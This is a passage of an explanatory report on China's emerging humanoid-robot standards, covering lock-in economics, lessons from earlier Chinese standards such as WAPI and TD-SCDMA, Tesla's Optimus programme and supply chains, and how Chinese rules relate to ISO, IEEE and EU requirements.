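Firms can also reach compatibility without a committee, by converging through their separate choices, following a leader, or using converters (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011, *Four Paths to Compatibility*). Chinese makers of robot joints were already converging on rotary designs before November. If they would have agreed on a common joint by 2028 anyway, a standard in 2026 adds only two years of savings for the industry.

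### How can an industry get stuck with a poor design?

Economists use "lock-in" for a state in which an industry keeps a poorer design because switching has become too costly. Their favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard, described by David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Its inventor rearranged the letters to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming, and the manufacturer Remington brought the layout close to its final form in 1873. Only about 5,000 of these machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered machines that did not jam and more sensible keyboards, but the new method of touch typing had developed around QWERTY. Typists learned the layout that employers already had, which gave employers more reason to buy it. David argues that competition drove the industry to standardize too early and on the wrong system.

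Training data could entrench a humanoid standard, much as typists' skills could entrench a keyboard layout. A factory might replace a robot's hand in an afternoon, but a model trained on thousands of hours of recordings from the old hand could need a lot of retraining. A poor hand standard could therefore survive because of the recordings made with it.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 to each user after 100 adoptions, while technology B is worth 4 at first and 34 after 100 adoptions. Each newcomer picks A because it is better at the time, although everyone would gain more from B once it had more than 30 users. Arthur argued that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse this outcome.

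Switching is hard partly because whoever switches first is at the greatest disadvantage. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) call the resulting reluctance to switch "excess inertia". The first robot maker to adopt a better connector would find few suppliers for it, so every maker might wait for another to move. They also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which an industry switches too readily and strands the owners of older machines. A factory that bought robots in 2026 might then be unable to find replacement joints in 2029. Their model also shows that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. In China's current price war, the winning design could come from whichever maker can afford to lose money longest.

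Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have made far too much of this. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. But according to their *Path Dependence* (1998), August Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study, which was rigged in his keyboard's favour.

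They also object that Arthur's example leaves out foresight and salesmanship. If B will eventually be worth much more than A, B's owner can offer early users a discount, and buyers who expect B to catch on will choose it anyway. Sony's Beta videotape had a two-year head start, but VHS overtook it because VHS could record for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but it does little to justify the committee's early standards. If markets can escape from bad standards, they can probably also find good ones without government help. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about government rules, because nobody can profit from selling a better law. If state-owned buyers insisted on a poor official connector, the inventor of a better one couldn't win them over with a discount. But if David is right, waiting for the market can also lead to lock-in, since no committee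 imposed QWERTY.

### Is there a design worth fixing yet?

William Abernathy and James Utterback argued in the 1970s that new industries tend to begin in a "fluid" phase, when products vary widely and customers' requirements are vague. Utterback notes in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that even the relative importance of different kinds of performance may keep changing. Eventually a "dominant design" may emerge, after which firms compete more on price and improve the product in smaller steps.

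Humanoids fit the early phase in most respects. Makers still disagree about whether to use wheels or legs, and about how a hand should sense touch. Many customers want a robot for performances or research, so makers learn little from these sales about what a factory needs. But falling prices and many competitors are more typical of the next phase, and joints seem to be closer to a dominant design than whole robots are.

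Settling on one design can be very good for an industry. After the Douglas DC-3 appeared in 1936, airliners saw no major design innovation until the jets of the 1950s. During those years of small refinements, the operating cost of carrying a passenger one mile fell by another 50%, according to a passage from Abernathy and Utterback in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010). But a committee that had set a standard airliner design in 1926, ten years before the DC-3, would have chosen a much worse one.

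### When does it pay to wait?

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that standardizing now gains the industry *G* a year over the *T* years it would otherwise wait. With probability *p*, the choice is wrong and costs *S* to undo. Acting now pays if:

*G* × *T* > *p* × *S*

If *G* = 10, *T* = 3 and *S* = 50, the gain from acting now is 30. The committee should act if the chance of a mistake is 0.4, because the expected cost is 20, but wait if the chance is 0.7, because the expected cost is then 35. The gain and the expected cost are equal when the chance is 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published estimates for humanoids.

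The model overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that waiting removes all risk of a mistake. Suppose three more years of experience would lower the chance of a mistake from 0.7 to 0.3. Waiting would then save 0.4 × 50, or 20, which is less than the 30 it gives up, so the committee should act now after all.

The model also assumes the same gain every year, although a common connector is worth little while hardly anyone is making robots. Suppose the gains were instead 2 in the first year, 8 in the second and 20 in the third, which still add up to 30. Suppose also that the chance of a mistake starts at 0.7 and that each year of experience lowers it by 0.1, which is worth 5. Waiting through the first year is worthwhile because the lost gain is only 2, but waiting through the second is not, because the lost gain is 8. A short delay can therefore be better than acting at once or waiting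 the full three years.

Mistakes in a standard are also cheaper to undo early. Replacing a bad connector costs much less with 50,000 robots in use than with five million, which is a good argument for trying a standard early and revising it quickly. If firms keep the bad connector, they avoid the cost of switching but lose a little on every robot they make. Firms may also ignore a voluntary standard, in which case it brings neither the benefits of common rules nor the cost of a mistake.

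### What happened to China's earlier standards?

WAPI was a Chinese security standard for wireless networks. In May 2003, China issued rules making it compulsory from 1 December, according to *WAPI* (2004), a presentation by Rollins, a trade policy director at an American technology industry group. The government later postponed the deadline to June 2004. Foreign firms could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese companies that the government had chosen, as Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005).

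The chipmakers Intel and Broadcom said they wouldn't make equipment that complied with WAPI, China's wireless encryption standard. In April 2004, after talks with American officials, China postponed the WAPI rule indefinitely, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI in 2006. InformationWeek reported that 22% of ISO members supported WAPI, compared with 86% for the rival 802.11i, and that voters worried about WAPI's lack of openness.

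WAPI is weak evidence about setting rules early, because Wi-Fi was already on sale around the world. China was trying to replace a working standard with one that outsiders could not freely inspect. A humanoid standard would run into similar trouble if foreign suppliers had to go through a Chinese competitor to use it.

TD-SCDMA, China's standard for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, did at least reach customers. According to Marukawa, the government protected it by providing 700 million yuan for development, reserving a generous share of radio spectrum, and making China Mobile use it although the company preferred a rival standard. The government also refused to let other operators start 3G services until TD-SCDMA was ready, so 3G began in China only in 2009, eight years after it had started elsewhere.

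China Mobile had more than 70% of the country's 2G subscribers but only around 40% of its 3G subscribers up to the end of 2012, partly because few handsets worked with TD-SCDMA. The service was also slow and unreliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the company's total 3G investment at about 200 billion yuan, or roughly 1,000 yuan for each of its 192 million 3G subscribers at the end of 2013. RCR Wireless News' *RIP* reports that by the time the network was five years old, China Mobile had decided to phase it out.

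Yan and Li nevertheless count TD-SCDMA as a success and WAPI as a failure, while Marukawa calls TD-SCDMA a failure. They disagree partly about which results to count. The work on TD-SCDMA led to TD-LTE, a 4G standard that 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted by October 2013. That was progress for Chinese engineers, but Chinese phone users had waited years for 3G. Most of that delay came from keeping rival technologies out of the market. MIIT hasn't kept rivals out of the humanoid market, since makers can still sell robots that don't meet the November standards.

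Marukawa also argues that standards matter less once it becomes easy to switch between them. By 2013, one handset could work on five kinds of network, so users of a minority standard lost little. The same could happen with the messages that robot joints send and receive, because software can translate between formats. Mismatched bolts are harder to fix, because an adapter plate at the wrist adds weight at the end of the arm, so the motors have to work harder and the robot can lift less.

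The charging plug is the best Chinese example of a standard that came before its market. China issued GB/T 20234, its recommended national standard for charging connectors, in December 2011, when only about 8,000 electric and plug-in hybrid cars were sold there in a year. Some cars and chargers that followed the first edition still could not work together. In December 2015, China tightened the standard's rules on safety and locking and revised the companion standard on communication. New plugs still fitted old sockets, although some equipment needed a software update.

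Annual sales had reached only about 330,000 by then, so the correction was still fairly cheap. In 2023, another revision raised the fast-charging plug's maximum current from 250 to 800 amps but kept the basic design. China also published a standard for a separate, higher-power connector that year. Sales reached nearly 13 million in 2024, but subsidies and cheaper batteries contributed far more to this growth than the plug. American drivers, by contrast, still faced three kinds of fast-charging plug in 2023, when most carmakers began to move to Tesla's.

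A charging plug is easier to standardize than a robot hand because it has one narrow job, and its designers could leave room for more current. A hand may have to hold an egg in one job and a drill in another, and nobody yet knows which jobs will matter most.

### Which rules are safe to set early?

The cost of correcting a mistake varies a great deal between types of rule. The judgements below apply the timing model to humanoids.

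| Type of rule | What a mistake would require | Reasonable timing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and identity codes | New wording in contracts and changes to databases | Now |
| Test methods | Repeat tests, and new comparisons between robots | Now, with regular revision |
| Timing and calibration of training data | New recordings if the missing information can't be recovered | Now |
| Software messages | Updates or translation software | Soon, while leaving room for additions |
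| Connectors and mounting dimensions | New frames, moulds and spare parts | Once makers have largely converged |
| The design of a whole hand | All of the above, and often retrained models | After much more use in real jobs |

Test methods are safer than pass marks. A good way to measure grip strength will still be useful if hands change completely, but a required minimum strength could push makers towards heavy hands that most customers don't need. The L0–L5 grades are also riskier than the tests behind them, because to turn many results into one grade, the committee has to decide which abilities matter most before customers have worked that out.

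Safety rules are a partial exception, because waiting may lead to injuries. A provisional limit on how hard a robot may push a person is worth setting even if engineers expect to change it later.

The committee doesn't have to settle everything at once. It can do plenty of useful work on terms and tests while makers try out different hands. According to Xinhua, the August draft guide lists meeting urgent needs first among its principles, and notes that more than 100 humanoid standards are in development or preliminary research in China and abroad.

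### Could large firms write the rules for themselves?

Large firms have an opportunity to shape the standards in their favour, since the founders of Unitree and AgiBot are both vice-chairs of the standards committee. A connector close to one firm's existing design would cost that firm almost nothing and force its rivals to buy new moulds. A grading test could give extra weight to running, which suits a maker of agile robots, or to careful handling, which suits a maker of factory robots. Even a fair standard gives firms that see the drafts early more time to prepare.

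The history of GSM suggests this head start can be valuable. Marukawa found that Japanese handset makers, which had not helped create the standard, had to pay licence fees of 6–10% of a handset's price. The specifications were public, but outsiders had trouble getting the details and keeping up with several upgrades. In 2004, Nokia, which had helped create GSM, held 32% of the world handset market, while the largest Japanese maker had 2.3%. The advantage didn't last. By 2013, Apple was far more successful than Nokia, despite having had no part in creating GSM or its successors.

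Large firms may also prefer a weak standard to one that favours them. Unitree has little to gain from a common joint. If nearly every joint already on sale complies with SJ/T 12356, the drafters may have left the difficult choices open to avoid a dispute. Such a standard would do little harm but also save little money.

Most of the standards are only recommended, so a firm that dislikes them can ignore them, but this protection may not last. The electric-car charging standard was also only recommended, but the authorities later required new chargers and new cars to follow the revised version from January 2017. A small robot maker could face the same pressure sooner if state-owned buyers start to cite the standards in tenders.

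The groups that draft individual standards matter much more than the February plan, which set no dimensions or pass marks. Defenders of the process can also point out that more than 120 organisations helped write the plan, and that rivals such as Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH have good reason to stop each other from getting their own way. But a start-up with 30 engineers may not be able to spare one for months of drafting meetings. Customers would be a useful check in the drafting groups, because they have no connector design of their own to promote.

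The draft guide's promise of "dynamic updates" is more reassuring for terms and tests than for hardware, because an update doesn't change the robots and moulds that firms have already paid for. Firms that benefit from the old version may also resist a new one. The charging standard shows that updates can work if new parts still fit old ones, so the committee could require this compatibility in any revision to the joint standard.

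Outsiders could test for favouritism by comparing the requirements in SJ/T 12356 with the joints each maker sold in 2025. If the large firms on the committee had to change nothing while most small firms had to redesign their joints, that would be suspicious. It wouldn't prove favouritism, because the large firms may have had better joints.

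## How does China's approach compare with Tesla's?

Journalists comparing the two in March were right that Chinese firms were selling humanoids and Tesla was not, which was still true in early December. Their cost comparisons were less reliable, because Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has only a target price. Tesla has probably narrowed the gap in output more than its lack of sales suggests. American companies lead in AI models for robots, although Tesla may not be among the leaders. Nobody in either country has a humanoid that can do a wide range of jobs well.

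### What does each approach gain and lose?

Suppose engineers want to move the motors for a robot's fingers from the hand into the forearm. If their company makes its own hands, arms and control software, one manager can order all the changes at once. If it buys its hands, it has to persuade a supplier who may have twenty other customers happy with the old version. The integrated company still needs internal standards so that its teams' parts fit together, but it can keep them secret and change them at any time.

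Shared suppliers make it easier for robot makers to try new parts. If a better hand with the same connector comes onto the market, a maker can buy one and test it that week. China's 140 or so makers also try many designs at once, so one company's poor design choice doesn't delay the others, whereas a poor choice of hand design at Tesla delays its whole programme.

Which approach gives longer production runs depends on how many robots the integrated firm can sell. Tesla's first production line is meant to make a million robots a year, about twenty times the number of humanoids likely to ship worldwide in 2026. At that volume, Tesla would gain little from sharing parts. At a few thousand a year, it would have to spread the cost of each custom mould over fewer parts than a joint supplier with many customers would.

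Custom parts also complicate bargaining. A supplier who builds a line for a part that only Tesla uses may fear that Tesla will demand a lower price once the money is spent. If only one supplier can make the part, Tesla has to worry that the supplier will demand a higher price. Common parts reduce both risks, because each side can deal with somebody else. Tesla can also protect itself by making the part. Tesla (2026) told investors on its second-quarter earnings call that it has "never hesitated" to bring a part in-house when it can't find a good partner.

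In practice, companies mix the two approaches. Unitree makes most of its own parts, so it is organised much more like Tesla than like a small Chinese maker that buys its joints and hands. Tesla designs the circuit boards in Optimus but has suppliers make them, and it depends on Samsung and TSMC for chips. The advantages of shared suppliers in China have so far come from a dense cluster of parts makers, not from standards.

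### Where does Optimus stand?

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at its plant in Fremont, California, in May 2026, then began converting the space for Optimus. On 21 October it announced that Optimus production had started there. According to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), Tesla called these its first production-quality robots and said its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, although the hardware would keep changing. Tesla's long-term target for a second line in Texas is ten million robots a year.

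Most of Tesla's Fremont line is in place, but chief executive Elon Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Full speed would be about 20,000 robots a week.

Tesla doesn't disclose how many Optimus robots it currently makes. Its third-quarter report left the space for Optimus capacity empty and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The best estimate comes from the technology news site The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The site reported that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

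If that is right, Tesla was building humanoids in August about as fast as AgiBot, which averaged roughly 400–450 a week between April and September. This would not show up in shipment counts, because Tesla keeps its robots and uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. The ones in its factories work under supervision in closed-off areas, on tasks that engineers have programmed individually. They are the third version of Optimus, and Lambert reports that the version Tesla plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability tests.

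Tesla is well behind its own schedule. Of the items below, the production targets come from Longport, an investor news service, and the other two come from Fortune (2026).

| Earlier target | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Tesla reportedly dropped the target, mainly because of the hand |
| "Low production" by 2025, for Tesla's own factories | A few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 |
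| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Several hundred a week by August |
| Other companies using Optimus in 2026 | Deliveries now expected around the end of 2027 |

Even if output rose steadily from 400 a week in August to 1,000 at the end of December, Tesla would build only about 15,000 robots in those five months. Musk's latest forecast, from early December, was no more ambitious. He expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

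The hand is still the hardest part of Optimus to get right. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and that the custom gears are not yet reliable. Musk also wants to be sure the robot lasts more than a month. Chinese makers struggle with hands too, but they can buy from several specialist suppliers competing on price. 易 reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest one to arrive limits how many robots Tesla can finish.

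Tesla can survive delays that would bankrupt most Chinese start-ups. It spent $2.76 billion on research in the third quarter, about ten times Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of the year. But that money also paid for work on cars, chips and robotaxis, and Tesla's operating profit fell 56% from a year earlier.

### Is the Chinese robot really cheaper?

In March, El Cronista compared the actual price of Unitree's G1 with an estimate for Tesla's Optimus. *China's humanoid robots are steps ahead of Musk's* (Yang, 2025) reports that Musk's target is about $20,000 in today's dollars, assuming a factory that can build a million robots a year. Nobody has paid that price, and Tesla hasn't published what an Optimus costs to build.

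The two robots are also very different. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, half as much as the 70-kilogram robot Musk describes, and it sells mostly for research and performances. Yang calls Unitree's cheapest humanoid, at about $6,000, far less sophisticated than Optimus. A Chinese robot built for factory work would be a fairer comparison. The average price of these robots is very roughly $40,000–70,000, based on MERICS figures, while the cheapest ones advertised this summer cost about $13,000. Tesla's target price falls between the cheapest and the average, so Optimus might be quite competitive if Tesla met it.

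The price of actuators, the motorised units that move a robot's joints, shows how hard that would be. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots, robot joints* (2026), citing the news site Ars Technica, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley estimated a set for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere. Even the Chinese set would cost more than Tesla wants to charge for the whole robot.

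If Tesla sells its robot at cost for $20,000 and actuators are half of the parts cost, it can spend $10,000 on them. At the 15% learning rate used earlier for joints, cumulative output would have to grow about 30-fold to bring a Chinese supplier's price down from $22,000, and about 1,800-fold to bring a non-Chinese supplier's down from $58,000. If each had already made enough actuators for 1,000 robots, the Chinese supplier would reach $10,000 after about 29,000 robots and the other after 1.8 million, which is almost two years of production at Fremont's full planned rate. A redesign could shorten this a great deal, but buying in China is the easier way to reach $20,000.

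Morgan Stanley's Chinese figure may already be too high. By June, all the parts for a useful wheeled humanoid cost about $21,000, and Unitree's average humanoid probably cost less than half of that to make in 2025. Either Morgan Stanley assumed a larger, more demanding robot, or prices have fallen since.

### How much does Optimus depend on China?

Musk told investors in July that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, and that Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. One Chinese supplier can make 10,000 joints a month, but those joints suit robots that Chinese firms already sell. Tesla wants a hand as capable as a person's and a body that lasts for years. Part of the shortage therefore comes from Tesla's decision to design its own parts. But EngineAI's founder made a similar complaint in March, so the problem isn't only Tesla's.

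Tesla still buys a lot from China. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an Ars Technica report that the company is trying to build Optimus with many Chinese-made components. Tesla has not published a list of suppliers, but the Chinese financial press often names Sanhua and Tuopu, two car-parts makers that already work with Tesla, as actuator suppliers. In April 2025, Musk said China's export controls on rare-earth magnets, which are used in small, powerful motors, had affected Optimus.

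Tesla plans to rely less on suppliers. Optimus 4, which it wants to build in Texas, would be "much more vertically integrated", and Tesla would probably do much of the circuit-board work itself. That may also improve quality, which Lambert reports suppliers have struggled to maintain at higher volumes. But motors made in Texas would still need magnets, and China has a near monopoly on processing the rare earths used in them.

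Other American makers have also tried to control their most important parts:

- Figure designs its own actuators, hands and batteries, and in 2025 announced a factory of its own for up to 12,000 robots a year.
- Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, whose parts company, Hyundai Mobis, agreed in January 2026 to supply actuators for its Atlas robot.
- Agility, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, has the German bearing and actuator maker Schaeffler as an investor.

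Boston Dynamics may have the most promising of the three arrangements, because a large car-parts maker can produce actuators in volume without Boston Dynamics having to build the factory. All three could still involve Chinese magnets or smaller parts further down the supply chain.

China depends on foreign parts as well. MERICS reports that Schaeffler and the Japanese firms THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. A Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, gears, screws and sensors gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. China's advantage is therefore mostly in price, volume and having so many suppliers close together, while it is still behind Japan on the most precise parts.

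### Who is ahead in AI software and chips?

The same ranking gives American companies an A for computing and data processing. Google DeepMind introduced the first vision-language-action model, RT-2, and according to MERICS remains a leader with Gemini Robotics. Nvidia's GR00T and Figure's Helix are other prominent American models. MERICS found that Chinese teams were progressing in narrower areas, such as grasping or navigation, but lacked a strong general model.

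That judgement may be out of date. In the Qwen team's own test, its general model has since done better than a leading American one on unfamiliar robots. The American lead has probably shrunk since the start of the year.

Tesla's own position is harder to judge, partly because it has published no test results that would allow a comparison with Google's or Alibaba's models. Tesla wants Optimus to turn camera images directly into movements, as its driving software does. The robot would learn from Tesla's factory workers, videos and a small number of high-quality demonstrations, then improve through practice. In October, Musk said the company was still working through problems with the AI's design.

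Tesla has millions of cars recording how people drive, but no such fleet of robots. It therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, according to *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). The upper figure is close to the number of robots that CAICT cites as enough to collect, in a year, the data for a robot equivalent of ChatGPT. At the recording rate CAICT assumes, Tesla would get 6–12 million hours of data a year, roughly what CAICT expects from all of China's training centres in 2026.

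As a single company, Tesla has an advantage in combining data because all its robots would have the same arms, cameras and hands. It wouldn't need a national data standard to combine their recordings, and a skill that one robot learned should work on the others. But Tesla hasn't finished designing the hand. If the commercial version has different fingers, some of the recordings from the current one will become less useful, a problem similar to the one Chinese makers face when they share data.

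Chinese makers already share one important part, though no committee chose it. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTECH, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer for robots. Sharing a computer lets them use the same development tools but exposes them to a single American supplier. MERICS notes that US export controls have not focused on such chips, but that this could change as the chips become more powerful.

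Tesla designs its own chips, which protects it from Nvidia's prices but adds another possible source of delay. It plans to put its next chip, AI5, in Optimus around April 2027. 胡 reports that AI5 has about ten times the computing power of the current chip. Musk has warned that without a new chip factory, a shortage of AI chips would limit how many robots Tesla could make.

### Who is getting useful work out of the robots?

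China is slightly ahead of Tesla in putting humanoid robots to commercial use. Some Chinese robots already work in pharmacies and factories, while Tesla's Optimus has no outside customers. Andreas Brauchle, a consultant at Horváth, also put China ahead in early commercialization, according to IBTimes UK's *China Is Closing In on the Humanoid Robot Future*. But most Chinese humanoids still go to research, shows and training.

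Musk's statements about Chinese competitors have varied. In April 2025, he was confident that Tesla would be first but worried that Chinese companies would take second to tenth place. In January 2026, he called China by far the biggest competition in humanoids. In October, he said that nobody was close to Tesla. Lambert thinks that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla.

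Musk's main argument is that the other humanoids in impressive videos are following a script or being controlled by a person, and that no humanoid can yet do general tasks. MERICS says much the same about Chinese videos. But the criticism applies equally to Optimus, which also has to be programmed for each factory job. Musk promised a video by late December of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

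Measured speeds and success rates, like those in the sample job from MIIT's June programme, would be stronger evidence than a video. If Tesla published such figures for a job in its own factory, along with how often a person had to step in, buyers could compare Optimus directly with Chinese robots, even if Tesla never used a Chinese standard.

### Would Chinese part standards help Tesla or hurt it?

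China's standards probably neither help nor hurt Tesla for now. SJ/T 12356 and SJ/T 12357 cover whole joints and hands, which Tesla designs for itself, so a common connector wouldn't save it much. Tesla could benefit indirectly if common joints led Chinese factories to make more of the bearings, sensors and gears that also go into its own joints.

If such pieces make up 30% of the cost of Tesla's actuators and the standards make them 10% cheaper, a $22,000 set would cost $660 less. Losing access to Chinese suppliers would add $36,000 on Morgan Stanley's figures, more than fifty times as much. The 30% and 10% are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

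The standards could hurt Tesla by helping its rivals. Small Chinese makers that buy their parts would benefit most, because they could offer a decent robot without paying to develop joints. Suppliers might also lose interest in custom work for Tesla if they could sell one standard joint to fifty other firms. Tesla's planned volumes are large enough to keep suppliers interested, but only if they believe Tesla will reach those volumes, and its missed targets make that harder to believe.

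Tesla also risks, largely regardless of standards, that a Chinese supplier that learns to make gears durable enough for Optimus will use the same skills for other customers, even if Tesla owns the design. Common tests would increase this risk because the supplier could prove the quality of its gears to any buyer. This gives Tesla a reason to make its most difficult parts itself, even where a supplier would be cheaper.

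The standards could put Tesla at a disadvantage if it tried to sell Optimus in China. Tesla has no seat on the committee, and a state-owned factory could ask for an intelligence grade under a test that Tesla's rivals helped to write. But Tesla doesn't expect to deliver a robot to any outside customer for another year, so export controls are a more urgent concern. From 29 December, Chinese suppliers will need a licence to export certain integrated joints, whichever standard they meet.

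## Can Chinese standards spread abroad as trade barriers rise?

Chinese rules for parts and data could spread to countries that buy many Chinese robots, but they are unlikely to replace the international safety rules that Europe plans to use. The United States has closed its market to most new foreign-made humanoids, whatever standards they meet. China's new export licensing rules may also make foreign firms wary of relying on Chinese parts, although the rules exempt much more humanoid hardware than early reports suggested.

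### How does a national standard gain force abroad?

The formal route for spreading Chinese standards abroad is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its electrical counterpart, the IEC. At ISO's main ballot, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries voted, China would need support from 19 others. Approval matters because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. China has lost such a vote before, on its wireless standard WAPI.

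Exports can spread a standard abroad even if no standards body votes to adopt it. Suppose a warehouse operator in Malaysia buys 50 Chinese humanoids. It will want spare hands that fit them, and may want more robots that can learn from the first batch's recordings. Other suppliers then have a reason to copy the Chinese connector, even if no Malaysian rule requires it.

So far, though, most Chinese humanoids have stayed in China. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that only about 2,300 went abroad in the first half of 2026, too few to set a world standard.

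A Chinese company's own design may also spread abroad. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that in June Nvidia presented a humanoid reference design, meant for other developers to follow, that uses Unitree's chassis. Foreign laboratories that copy it will learn to work with Unitree's connectors, whether or not those connectors match the committee's standard.

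Chinese standards could also spread a third way, through foreign suppliers that want Chinese customers. If Chinese robot makers asked Schaeffler and NSK for a particular durability test on their screws, the two firms would probably run it and also show the results to customers in Stuttgart or Osaka. This depends on Chinese customers asking for the standard, and there is little sign of that yet.

Foreign firms also need to know which Chinese standard to follow. SESEC's list shows that the national subcommittee for AI is drafting its own guidelines on training grounds and evaluation, which MIIT's November standards also cover. The list marks the subcommittee's project on grading embodied AI as "canceled".

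### What are the international bodies working on?

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, revision | Safety of service robots | Public enquiry closed in November 2024 |
| ISO 26264-1 | Datasets for humanoid robots | Working draft from April 2026 |
| IEEE P3960 | Operating systems for embodied AI in industry | Project approved in February 2026 |
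| IEEE P3927 | Requirements and tests for embodied AI in industry | Project approved in February 2026 |

The first of these matters most for factories. An emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm can cut the power, but a humanoid without power falls over and could injure someone nearby. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial machines with any number of legs, wheels or arms. A humanoid in a hotel is closer to the service robots in ISO 13482, which ISO and the European standards body CEN are revising together, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*.

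No single company or regulator writes ISO 25785-1. Novanta, an American components maker, takes part in the process, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes manufacturers and safety engineers debating the wording for days at a time. Drafting began in July 2025, months before MIIT set up its humanoid committee.

The IEEE, a US-based engineers' association, has had a humanoid study group of more than 60 people. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, an American standards body, led the group, according to The Robot Report. It wanted a common classification of humanoids, measures of stability and guidance on how robots and people should interact. But its report is a roadmap for later standards and sets no rules itself, as Prather makes clear in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*.

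Two IEEE projects are closer to China's work. The *Standard for Embodied Intelligence Capability Requirements and Assessment Methodology in Industry* will define maturity levels and a way to test for them, much like China's L0–L5 grades. The *Standard for System Architecture for Embodied Intelligence Operating Systems in Industry* covers software modules, interfaces and security. IEEE approved both projects on 12 February 2026, sixteen days before the Chinese plan came out.

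The ISO project on datasets also overlaps with a Chinese standard, SJ/T 12354. The ISO project applies to two-legged and wheeled humanoids in industry, services and medicine, and includes rules on data quality, security and privacy, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Chinese experts could offer parts of SJ/T 12354 as draft text. Foreign firms that follow the ISO standard might then be following Chinese labelling rules.

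China has some experience of leading such work. Its experts led IEC 63310, a 2025 standard on robots that help older people at home. SESEC reports that MIIT's committee and the electronics standards institute CESI have promised to work with foreign researchers and companies on humanoids, but this commits nobody to a particular text. None of the five projects in the table specifies connectors for joints or hands. China could propose an international standard for these connectors, but it would first need a national one specific enough to be worth copying.

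### Does a Chinese standard help a robot enter Europe?

Meeting the Chinese standards helps a maker sell in the EU a little, mostly with paperwork. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. A maker selling a humanoid for factory work in the EU has to assess its risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements, keep a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the robot. Importers have to check that the maker has done this.

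Several of the requirements matter particularly for humanoids:

- The maker must protect safety-related software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.
- The robot must allow a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload.
- A machine that moves around autonomously needs a supervisory function, so that a person can stop it from a distance.
- An independent body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions.

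Whether the last requirement applies depends on the robot's design. If a neural network folds the towels and a separate, conventional circuit stops the arm when a person comes close, the maker can usually do the assessment itself. If the network also decides when to stop, the maker may need an outside assessment. It is unclear whether the wording covers networks that stop learning before the robot is sold.

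European law gives no special status to SJ/T or GB/T standards. A maker gets a legal presumption that its robot complies only by following a European standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, or specifications that the Commission has adopted. A Chinese maker can still put Chinese test results in its technical file, but it has to show how they help prove that the robot meets the European requirement. A measurement of joint torque might help, but an L3 intelligence grade would be almost no use in showing whether the robot could crush somebody's fingers. The records behind China's identity codes could make the software log easier to keep.

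ISO 25785-1 is a better route into Europe. According to the German standards body DIN, CEN began adopting it in parallel in January 2026, and its exclusions include freezers, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and loads such as molten metal. If the Commission lists the finished standard, a robot that meets it will have a presumption of conformity for the hazards it covers. The standard was still a committee draft in June, so it will almost certainly be too late for January 2027. Until it is listed, American and Chinese makers will both have to argue their own safety case.

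China's best chance of shaping what European factories require is therefore to influence the ISO text. If China's own safety standard differed from that text, Chinese exporters would have to pass a second set of tests.

### What did the United States ban?

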